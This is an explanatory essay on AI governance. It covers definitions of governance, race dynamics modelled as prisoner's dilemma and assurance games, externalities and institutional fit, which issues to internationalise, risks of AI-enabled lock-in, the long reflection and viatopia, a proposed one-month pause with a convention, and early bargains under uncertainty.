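# AI governance: what it means, what it aims at, and how its four functions work in practice

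## What governance means and why it is needed

AI governance is the set of norms, institutions and processes that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes laws, regulators, technical standards, companies' internal rules and researchers' unwritten expectations of one another. Global governance is governance across borders, where no authority stands above states. The term "global governance" spread in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when public figures and political scientists wanted a name for efforts to handle problems that no government could manage alone, such as ozone depletion. Researchers working on AI adopted this vocabulary and some of the confusions in it.

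### Governance and government

The usual distinction between government and governance comes from Rosenau's *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics* (1992). In Rosenau's account, both are systems of rule with a purpose. A government has formal authority backed by police powers, while governance rests on shared goals. Governance may or may not be backed by law, and it need not rely on police to get compliance. It therefore works only if most of those it affects accept it, or at least the most powerful of them do, whereas a government can function despite widespread opposition.

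Rosenau also distinguished governance from order, which can arise without anyone intending it. Buyers and sellers haggling in a market arrive at a stable price that none of them set out to produce. Officials who watch the same market for unfair practices are governing it, because they intend to keep it orderly.

The Commission on Global Governance, in *Our Global Neighborhood* (1995), defined governance more broadly, as the sum of the ways in which "individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs". Its examples include a neighbourhood co-operative that installs and maintains a water pipe, and a stock exchange that regulates itself under national government oversight. The commission added that none of this implies a world government. Koenig-Archibugi's survey of the later literature, *Global governance* (2019), finds that most uses of the word share the idea of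 social steering that need not rely on hierarchy and command, but can also come about through self-organisation and bargaining. Pattberg (2006), in *Global Governance*, traces the word to the Greek *kybernan*, which refers to steering a ship.

It is more useful to define governance as an attempt at steering, which can fail, than as steering that succeeds. Rosenau held that governance is always effective, since people who watch it fail speak of anarchy or chaos and not of bad governance. By his definition, an AI rule that every company ignored would not count as governance. Later scholars did not keep to this usage. Koenig-Archibugi describes a line of research into how well or badly global institutions perform, which would make no sense if bad performance were impossible by definition.

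### Norms, institutions, processes and regimes

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how actors ought to behave. People at a bus stop follow an unwritten norm when they queue. They never formally agreed to it, but they glare at anyone who pushes in. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, similarly describes norms between states as a rough mutual understanding of which observable actions are unacceptable and what will follow if someone takes them. An advantage of unwritten norms is that they can arise without anyone's explicit consent, but they tend to be crude, and Dafoe warns that they are often inadequate.

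An institution is a lasting social structure that shapes behaviour. It can be an organisation, such as a public library, or a custom or rule, such as returning books on time, so a lasting norm is also an institution. A process is a series of steps by which people reach a decision or carry it out. For example, a town council that wants to close a road publishes its plan, hears objections and then votes.

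A regime is the set of norms, rules and decision procedures that actors accept in one issue area. One such regime governs international mail without a world government. A Norwegian postal worker will deliver a letter that carries only a Peruvian stamp because the world's postal services accept common rules for one another's mail and have a procedure for revising them.

AI has no single regime of this kind. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution or hierarchy among them. They contrast it with trade, where the World Trade Organization is the central institution. According to a Council of Europe inventory they cite, national authorities launched 154 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and international organisations launched 166. Klein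 and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, also expected a regime complex. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) still found no central body with the capacity or authority to coordinate these efforts.

### Two developers, two games

Developers may need steering even if they all want to avoid a disaster. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how they can still fail to be careful.

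Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are each about to finish a powerful model. Each can spend months testing its model (caution) or release it at once (haste), and must choose without knowing what the other will do. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is cautious | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is hasty** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

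If B is cautious, A gets 3 for being cautious and 5 for being hasty, because a hasty A takes the market while B is still testing. If B is hasty, A gets 0 for being cautious and 1 for being hasty. A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are hasty and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. This happens even though neither is stupid or badly informed. It is a collective-action problem, in which each actor's own best choice leaves everyone worse off than joint restraint would.

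Trust does not solve this problem. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be cautious. Caution then gives A 3*p* on average, while haste gives 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Haste is therefore better by 1 + *p*, whatever the value of *p*, and the surer A is that B will be cautious, the more A gains by rushing.

Suppose the payoff for haste against a cautious rival is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers are wary of an untested model. Two cautious developers then have no reason to switch, since 3 beats 2, and neither do two hasty ones, since 1 beats 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The expected payoff is still 3*p* for caution but is now 1 + *p* for haste, so A does better by being cautious when *p* is above one half. Trust alone is enough to sustain caution in this game, and a credible announcement or a visit to the other developer's laboratory might establish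 that trust without any punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 on haste would be enough, because it would reduce the payoff from haste against a cautious rival to less than 3. A fine of 1.5 would be too small, since that payoff would still be 3.5. Repeated dealings between the same two developers can also make caution worthwhile, provided that each can find out what the other did.

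Dafoe's agenda leans towards the dilemma as the better model of how real developers behave. He argues that when the first to arrive gains a great deal, competitors come under pressure to take less care than they should. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the same pressure on firms, which risk losing market share to less careful rivals if they delay a release for more testing. It also describes this pressure on governments, which may hesitate to slow their own industry if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Several leading developers have nonetheless voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which is some evidence for the more cooperative game, but the report finds little evidence of how well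 those measures work over time.

The payoff of 5 is right if most of the damage from a rushed model falls on people outside the company that made it. If the model would ruin the company itself, the payoff is wrong and the situation is closer to an assurance game.

### Harms that fall on others

Economists call a side effect of one actor's conduct on others an externality. Pollution is the textbook negative example, while invention is a positive one because others benefit from an idea they did not pay for. Institutions can raise overall welfare by discouraging conduct that harms others and encouraging conduct that benefits them. An institution "internalises" an externality when it makes the actor bear the cost or receive the benefit.

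The table above lists only what the two developers get, so it leaves out externalities on outsiders. Suppose that each hasty release also does 4 units of harm to the public. If both developers are cautious, society gains 6 in total. If both are hasty, the developers gain 2 between them and the public loses 8, for a total of −6. An agreement between the developers would end their race but might not protect the public from these losses, which the developers don't bear. But if a court or a tax made each developer pay for the harm, haste would earn 1 against a cautious rival and −3 against a hasty one, and caution would be the better choice in both cases.

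Real harms are harder to price and to attribute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subjects' consent, which cause psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. They doubt that existing liability law is adequate, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because responsibility is spread across those who develop the model, build applications on it, deploy them and use them.

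Small actors can create risks too. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) recount how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. After a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including known poisons such as the nerve agent VX and many other molecules that their software predicted would be far more toxic than VX. The company meant no harm, but someone else, quite possibly in another country, could use the same method to cause it. This is why Dafoe's agenda describes the extreme risks of AI as externalities that spill across borders and generations.

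### What "AI governance" covers

Dafoe's 2018 agenda treats AI governance as the problem of devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Dafoe distinguishes governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts around AI, from AI safety, which concerns the technical side of how AI is built. The definition has a clear purpose and is not limited to governments, but it leaves out many everyday uses of AI. "Advanced" AI meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2018, and "global" leaves out cases such as a city council buying software to screen welfare claims. Because the definition names a problem to solve, it also provides no term for the arrangements, good or bad, that already exist.

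Dafoe's later chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, fixes this by splitting the definition in two. Descriptively, AI governance refers to the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI is built and deployed. Normatively, it refers to the hope that these will promote good decisions, where good means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. The descriptive half includes even a badly drafted statute or a norm of secrecy among companies, and the normative half supplies a standard for criticising them. That standard doesn't settle what to do when the five qualities conflict, for instance when the most inclusive procedure is too slow to be safe. The definition also leaves out processes, which Dafoe's earlier slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), put first by defining governance as the processes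 by which people make and implement decisions. Processes belong in the definition because two countries with identical AI laws can get very different results if only one has a working procedure for investigating complaints.

A narrower, organisational meaning is common in business. Pattberg's inventory of the word "governance" includes corporate governance, or how people direct and control large companies, along with questions of accountability and transparency. Applied to AI, this means the roles, rules and checks through which an organisation controls its own AI systems, including who may approve a release, who reviews the training data and who answers for a failure. These decisions are the closest to the technology, and a definition limited to laws and treaties leaves them out. But the organisational meaning also has a large gap, since it covers only what happens inside a company. Both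 developers in the prisoner's dilemma could have excellent internal controls and still choose to rush, because the problem lies in how their choices interact, which neither can fix alone.

### Does an existing institution fit?

Once the externalities are known, one can ask what sort of institution could deal with them. Dafoe's Handbook chapter offers six tests of what he calls institutional fit:

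- Does the institution's spatial remit reach as far as the externality does?
- Does its remit cover the issue?
- Does it adequately and legitimately represent the people with a stake in the outcome?
- Does it have the technical competence?
- Does it have the institutional competence, that is, can it function well enough as an organisation to do the job?
- Does it have influence, such as the power to change material incentives?

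Dafoe uses self-driving cars as an example. The main externality is the driving software's effect on other road users, whom traffic safety agencies already protect, so the presumption is that these agencies should regulate it. But agencies that used to examine human drivers now have to judge software, using crash statistics from whole fleets and simulator trials. Hackers could take over an entire fleet at once, a far larger risk than any drunk driver poses. Courts have to divide liability between manufacturer and owner, and countries could benefit from harmonising their rules. The agencies have the right remit but need to build technical competence. Dafoe adds that the famous puzzle of whom a car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash gets far more attention than it deserves, since it has little to do with the work that would make people better off.

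The further a new problem lies from any competent and legitimate institution, the harder it is to adapt one to handle it. Sometimes the public misses out on a clear benefit for this reason alone. Dafoe writes that free digital copies of out-of-copyright books in every local library would be a great public good, and that a party was willing to scan the books and provide the service, but the United States Congress never updated copyright law to allow it. AI systems built in one country and used in a hundred others raise a problem with the first test, spatial remit, because no national agency's authority reaches that far.

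### When one country is not enough

Not every AI question needs an international answer. International cooperation is slow, and according to Bengio and colleagues it takes away some national sovereignty, some room for countries to try different rules, and some freedom to fit the rules to local conditions. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, therefore looked for the issues where the benefits of cooperation outweigh these drawbacks, using four factors that give states a reason to act together.

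The first of these is cross-border externalities. As already described, a harm that arises in one country affects another, whose government has no say over the developer.

In regulatory arbitrage, a firm escapes strict rules by moving to a place with lax ones. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this in *AI regulation* as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct it thinks harmful to its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to evade the rule. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its regulation across jurisdictions. One possible result is no regulation at all. Countries face the prisoner's dilemma again here, with lax rules in place of haste. Each gains by undercutting the others, but all of them may end up with weaker rules than any wanted.

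Uneven governance capacity is a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China, while people use such models nearly everywhere. Many governments therefore have to deal with systems made abroad, and some lack the experts to examine a model or the staff to follow up a complaint. Money, training and shared information help a regulator that has no engineers, but trust and fines do not.

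Interoperability concerns whether national rules and standards work together. When they do not, the market fragments, and a safety measure that works in one country may fail in another. For example, a label that identifies an image as AI-made is of little use where software cannot read it. Interoperability is the most tractable of the four because it resembles an assurance game. Once most countries have settled on a standard, few gain by leaving it, though they may disagree at first over whose standard to adopt.

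Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international action in five: oversight of the companies that provide computing power, content provenance (showing where a text or an image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the provenance of training data, the distribution of chips, and bias reduction. The Centre for Future Generations, a co-publisher of the study, would leave governance of those four areas to countries or internationalise it less. The ranking measures how much states would gain from cooperating, not whether they will, so an area can score high on all four factors and still make no progress because two rivals refuse to negotiate.

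### Objections to the concept

Critics have long complained that "governance" is too broad to mean anything. Lawrence Finkelstein, a political scientist whom Pattberg quotes, wrote in 1995 that people use the word because "we don't really know what to call what is going on". Pattberg counts at least ten separate uses. Scholars could also abandon a concept this broad, as they largely did with "transnational relations" by the 1980s. They had taken up that idea in the 1970s to cover every regular cross-border contact that involved someone other than a government, which made it so broad that researchers could hardly test it.

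Dingwerth and Pattberg (2006), in *Global Governance as a Perspective on World Politics*, respond to the complaint that the concept is too broad. They argue that concepts exist to put observations in order, and that this one still can if scholars use it more carefully, which concedes most of the complaint. The breadth is a real problem for AI, because a company's blog post about its principles and a criminal statute can both be called governance. Asking who sets an arrangement's rules, who measures, who implements and who enforces reduces the problem. For a blog post, usually only one of these questions has an answer.

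Others object that the word "governance" hides power. Pattberg reports a critical reading of global governance as a "hegemonic discourse", a way of speaking that makes the preferences of the strong sound like common sense. Realists, who explain international relations mainly in terms of power, are also sceptical. They think order between states comes from a balance of power or from the dominance of one state, and that international institutions have no force of their own.

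Some evidence supports the critics. Koenig-Archibugi finds conspicuous inequalities of power in global policymaking, with states still the most powerful. Campaign groups were highly visible at the United Nations conferences of the 1990s, but there is little sign that they persuaded governments. A study of 23 environmental regimes, however, found that states made deeper commitments where such groups had more access to the negotiations. Institutionalists offer the main reply to the realists. They accept that states matter most, but argue that institutions help states by supplying information, making promises more credible, defining what counts as cheating and improving the monitoring of compliance, all of which rivals in a prisoner's dilemma lack.

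A definition of governance can take account of power, as Rosenau's does. He adds that acceptance by the most powerful may be enough for governance to work. That should make readers of AI policy wary, because a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe do most of the development, as Tallberg and colleagues point out, while the consequences are global. Even technical work on common standards can benefit some countries more than others. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* warns that countries good at getting their frameworks recognised abroad could gain disproportionate influence over other countries' rules.

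The hardest objection is that people often disagree about the goal. Rosenau spoke of shared goals, and Benedict (2015), in *Global Governance*, defines the subject as the regulation of action worldwide "for the common good", but there is often no agreement on what the common good is. Dafoe takes an example from the American courts, where judges used an algorithm to help predict whether a defendant would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the system wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Later research showed that when the underlying rates differ between groups, every imperfect predictor must also differ between them in false positives, false negatives or calibration (how well the scores match actual rates). If any such difference counts as bias, every such predictor is biased. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters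 most, and Dafoe argues that the political community has not done so. Agreement is even harder to reach among great powers. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear war would be bad, yet the nuclear states still cannot get the world's arsenal down to the low hundreds.

The Commission on Global Governance gave a partial answer in 1995, when it described governance as a process for accommodating "conflicting or diverse interests". The payoff table supports this description. Each developer wants to beat the other and doesn't care how the other fares, and all they have in common is that both prefer 3 to 1. That shared preference is enough to make a binding rule worthwhile for both, but it doesn't settle what the rule should protect beyond their own interests, or who should have the power to enforce it. On enforcement, Dafoe warns that an authority strong enough to end the anarchy between states would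 carry its own risk of excessive centralisation, even global totalitarianism.

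## Intermediate outcomes, end goals and premature lock-in

People who disagree about the ultimate purpose of AI governance can still agree on much of what it should achieve first. An end goal is the state of affairs that governance should ultimately bring about, such as a flourishing, just or free society. An intermediate outcome is one worth reaching because it keeps good end goals achievable. A socialist and a libertarian want different societies, but neither will get the one they want if an engineered pandemic kills most of the population, or if a general uses AI-controlled weapons to take over the country.

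Four intermediate outcomes recur in writing on AI: no catastrophe happens, no small group seizes power, many different futures stay possible, and competent people make the biggest decisions. None has universal support. An actor that expects to win a struggle for power has little reason to end it, and someone certain of the right way to live may see no value in keeping other ways open. These outcomes appeal most to people who don't know who will win, or who doubt that they have the right answer.

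### Building capacity instead of blueprints

In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Dafoe sets out a two-stage model of how research can improve such decisions. Researchers first build up assets. Perhaps years later, a chief executive, a general or a head of state draws on them to make an important decision. Some assets are written answers, such as a technical method for checking compliance. Others include agreement among rivals about the risks, and advisers who understand the problem and have the decision-maker's trust.

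Dafoe estimates that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the answers it produces, such as researchers' growing competence, their standing with governments and the junior people they train. The figure is a personal judgement, made when he was running a centre that trained such people. Funders often value research only for its answers, which Dafoe calls the product model. That model suits a case like Covid-19 vaccines, where everyone could say in advance what a successful product would do. Dafoe also accepts that the written product matters more once a problem becomes clearer, for example when negotiators have to draft the constitution of a new institution.

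He prefers capacity mainly because nobody can foresee the circumstances a plan will have to fit. An agreement to control military AI would depend on which governments led, what they feared and which parts of the technology inspectors could access. He predicts that a blueprint drafted many years ahead would almost certainly fail. He draws an analogy with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. When governments tried to do so in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the characters of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

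The episode is better evidence against blueprints than for building capacity, since the Americans had brilliant experts and still got no agreement. But unlike a blueprint, which is useful only if its author guessed right, expertise is useful under many different plans and to people with different end goals.

### How lock-in could happen

Lock-in occurs when values, powers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. History has few complete examples, because rulers die, children reject their parents' beliefs, inventions upset old arrangements and rivals invade. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written by the philosopher William MacAskill and published by Forethought, describes how AI could weaken each of these sources of change. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Much of its work concerns artificial general intelligence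 (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the mental work that people can.

Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. Drawing on an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill describes what it could do:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and the army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that do not.
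3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they have kept to their first goal.

This would be like the American Supreme Court being able to ask the dead framers of the Constitution what they meant. Two governments could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's systems. The scheme depends on giving a system a goal that it will keep, and developers cannot yet be certain of doing that.

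A set of values could last because the people who hold it stay alive. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none would have died of old age. Values could also pass unchanged from one generation to the next. If most new minds are AI systems, their makers can choose what those minds want, and a dictator would not need to watch citizens he had designed to approve of him. A democracy could do something similar by training every new mind in the moral opinions of the day. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a zealot might choose to make his faith immune to evidence.

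A division of resources can last if defending them is much easier than taking them. MacAskill thinks this may be true of other star systems, so whoever gets one first could keep it indefinitely. The rule for first allocating them would then matter enormously. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful at the time, while an auction favours whoever is richest. The question could arise soon after an AI-driven surge in technology, because small probes could reach every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light, using only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

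None of these mechanisms has to be complete at the start. A government that can hold power for ten years may use those years to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because of it, the point of no return can come well before permanent control is technically possible. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That estimate assumes that AGI will probably arrive within decades and set off explosive technological progress. Slower progress would make lock-in less likely, because rulers would still die and their rivals would still invent things.

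### Value erosion

A dictator may lock in a constitution deliberately, but Dafoe's essay describes how competition could also lead to lock-in, even if nobody wants it. He generalises from developers who cut corners on safety to get ahead. When upholding a value such as privacy or rough economic equality puts a company at a disadvantage, a company that sacrifices some of it gains an edge, and its competitors must do likewise or fall behind. Their efforts then cancel out. If two equal firms each spend 1 unit of resources on winning, they have even odds. If each spends 10, they still have even odds, but they have used 18 more units that could have gone to something else. Dafoe calls this process value erosion. In the long run it could favour companies, countries or AI systems that care about nothing except competing, and these could lock in bad values.

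One reader of the essay objected that competition often makes products safer, since parents will pay extra for a safe pram. Carmakers who neglected safety, the reader argued, were giving buyers what they wanted. When Ford offered seat belts for $27, only 2 per cent of its customers bought them. On this view, the main problem is harm to third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. Rivals sacrifice little of it when extra effort barely changes their chances, as in a lottery or when one side is far ahead, and a great deal when they are nearly level. Harm to outsiders makes matters worse, but competitors can waste resources even if the danger falls only on themselves. The narrower claim is that competition erodes the values that customers and voters don't reward, and erodes them fastest when the race is close.

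### When lock-in is premature

Some lasting choices are good. A permanent end to slavery, for example, would lock in a value that few people would want to reconsider. Lock-in is premature when people make a choice before they have the relevant knowledge, before they have deliberated, or before the people it binds have a say in it.

Russia in the 1990s shows what can happen when people lack knowledge. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) recounts how the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. More thought might have helped the sellers, but even intelligent and morally serious people can reach bad conclusions. In an interview reprinted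 in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery. Representation is the hardest of the three to supply, because many of those who would be bound by a very long-lasting choice do not exist yet.

Nobody ever has complete knowledge or hears from everyone, so a choice is premature if waiting would improve it enough to outweigh the drawbacks of delay.

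### The long reflection and viatopia

Some philosophers would put off major decisions about humanity's future for a very long time. In *The Precipice* (2020), excerpted in *What is existential security?*, Toby Ord proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then enters a "long reflection" on what it truly values. Only afterwards does it take bold and possibly irreversible steps, such as redesigning human biology, to fulfil its potential.

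MacAskill had described the same idea in the interviews that MichaelA collected. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, without settling other star systems. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. Even a million years would be only 0.1 per cent. He wanted to lock in as little as possible and to keep even the method of moral inquiry open to change. AI systems could supply arguments, but he thought it reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He argued for the long reflection on the grounds that people with different values could share it as a goal, which makes it an intermediate outcome.

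MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, viatopia. A society has reached viatopia when it is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism and with what Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. Utopianism picks an ideal society and aims for it, and it has a bad record because each generation's ideal has appalled later ones. Protopianism fixes the most urgent problems one by one, but it gives no guidance when huge problems arrive together and society must choose, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought.

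His provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts with goods that help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help it choose its direction well, including open options, people who are motivated to reflect, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The last condition is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This stability would itself be a modest form of lock-in, and somebody would have to decide which arrangements to protect.

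Today's societies may not be wise enough to stop for 10,000 years, or even for ten. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) therefore proposes a beneficial use of escape velocity, in which a short pause can lead to further ones. The leading country would pause development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for one month. Its leaders may then see that they need another month, and after that a few more. Similarly, a constitutional convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

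Commenters on the post objected that people who want faster AI may refuse a short pause because they see it as the start of an indefinite one. They also found the analogy with power imperfect, because rulers who want to keep power go on wanting it, while a month of thought may not make people want more thought. A series of ever longer temporary constitutions could even lead gradually to lock-in.

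### A pause and a convention

In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill turns the one-month pause into a plan for governing an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up research so much that huge changes arrive within months or years. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed a threshold, guided by benchmarks for AI capability, investment and the wider economy. The threshold should come before AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and before any country is far stronger than the rest, so that rivals' threats are still credible. But it should come late enough that politicians can see what is ahead and negotiators can use good AI advice.

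The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel made its decision, and to host a convention during that month. Any country that also verifiably paused and did not try to steal AI models could send delegates. The delegates would draft treaties on matters that now have few or no rules, including limits on AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Another treaty might protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still have the final say. MacAskill's precedent is the United Nations Charter, which the Americans wrote almost entirely and which offered membership partly as a reward for joining the war against the Axis.

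He sees several advantages. A threshold turns a gradual process into an event that politicians can respond to. The United States loses little by pausing if it leads by much more than a month, and the convention could extend the pause. Machine-learning researchers could press the government to keep its promise by agreeing to stop work if it didn't.

MacAskill also raises serious doubts about the plan. It is only a sketch, and a world federation probably looked excellent as a sketch in the 1910s, before the League of Nations and the United Nations turned out to have little power. He answers that narrower treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone, have done better. Another doubt is that a United States on the verge of overwhelming power might refuse to pause. He replies that pausing would lower the risk of theft or attack by rivals, and that American leaders may fear the upheaval themselves.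 The United States might also ignore the treaties afterwards. His answer to this is weaker. He says it may choose to comply, or the treaties might include some means of enforcement. The plan works best if the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If it takes days, the delegates will arrive too late, and if it is very slow, ordinary politics can cope. A country only a few months ahead might also decide that pausing for even a month would give up too much of its lead.

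He thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate each of these issues now, without waiting for better advice. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the convention's enforcement and technical details would work, and describes most of the series as unfinished research that the organisation doesn't plan to continue. A reader also objected that the explosion might never come, or that the panel might announce one too early. Countries that don't believe an explosion will come might also promise a great deal because they never expect to have to deliver, which would make their promises hard to rely on.

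### Bargains that cannot wait

All these proposals assume that people will choose better once they know more. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's paper on early agreements, points out that some bargains are possible only while people know less. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can agree on terms before lightning strikes the house, but not after.

Suppose A and B face two equally likely outcomes. They can each keep whatever the outcome gives them, or agree now to split the total.

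| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A without a deal** | 100 | 25 |
| **B without a deal** | 25 | 100 |
| **Each with a deal** | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Both are averse to risk, so each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. Moorhouse models their satisfaction as the square root of what they own. Without a deal, each has an expected satisfaction of ½ × √100 + ½ × √25 = 7.5. With a deal, each is sure of 62.5 units and a satisfaction of √62.5, or about 7.91. Both gain, although the deal creates no new resources. Once outcome 1 has happened, A has 100 units and a satisfaction of 10, and will not give up 37.5 units to end up with a satisfaction of 7.91. A bargain is then no longer possible, even though neither has changed their values.

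Moorhouse then applies this to the United States and China. Assume that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and that each has an even chance. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. Satisfaction now rises with the logarithm of resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. The two sides need 200 units between them to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. This surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict:

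| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

Waiting therefore reduces the surplus on average. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will move them to 90–10 one way or the other, the surplus will fall to 6,016 in either case. The loss is smaller when one side already leads. From 90–10, equally likely moves to 85–15 and 95–5 would lower the average surplus to about 5,590. Both sides would still accept an equal split at odds up to about 92–8.

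The size of these gains depends on the assumption about risk. A government that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would value its even chance at about 5,000 units, the same as the deal offers, so it would have no reason to sign. An ideologue who cares only about ruling the whole world would prefer the gamble. The bargain suits actors with more ordinary ambitions, who would rather be sure of a large share than risk getting almost nothing.

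Individuals could make such bargains too. Moorhouse imagines a moral theory with a 10 per cent chance of proving true. Ava would value resources a hundred times more if it did, while Ben values them equally either way. Without a bargain, each will have 50 units whether or not the theory proves true. Ben could promise Ava all 50 of his units if it proves true, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding would rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and Ava's expected moral impact from 545 to about 1,040. An AI system that both trusted might judge whether the theory had proved true.

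The case for a deal between great powers goes beyond self-interest. It would leave the future less concentrated in one set of hands, and two systems could learn from each other and trade. But a power that later became able to take everything would have a strong reason to break its promise. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches, which works only if each can observe the other and no single breach is decisive. They might instead hand enforcement to AI systems they had built together. He is unsure whether any of this would hold, though "more hopeful than not".

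### Replies to early bargains

The strongest worry is that people will make these deals before they are wise enough. Someone who sells a claim to future wealth because they cannot imagine a use for it has made a mistake, and may never be able to earn the wealth back. This differs from buying insurance and never claiming on it, which people may regret but which isn't bad reasoning. Moorhouse accepts the worry and proposes safeguards, such as capping stakes at 10 per cent of each person's eventual claim, or letting a later AI system void a deal that was foolish when the parties made it. Deals could also expire. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. But with an expiry date, each side may race to be the stronger when talks reopen.

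Others would change the terms of the bargain. Commenting on Moorhouse's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and let wiser successors work out fair terms. This keeps the benefit of early agreement and leaves less to get wrong, but each side has to trust the successors. OscarD preferred a single superintelligence, built jointly and aligned to an agreed idea of the good, because two camps might fight or threaten each other. Michael Dickens thought two powers able to cooperate this well should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe, which is close to the aim of the proposed treaties to halt it.

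### The costs and powers of delay

Waiting has other drawbacks besides losing a bargain. If AI can cure diseases, people who might have been saved will die during a pause. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that limits on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, both of which a long reflection needs. Lukas Gloor, whose work MichaelA also excerpts, argues that keeping options open is less useful than it seems for people whose main concern is preventing terrible futures. If careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of those futures will already have been averted. The danger lies in the cases where such people never get control, and preserving their right to decide later doesn't reduce that danger.

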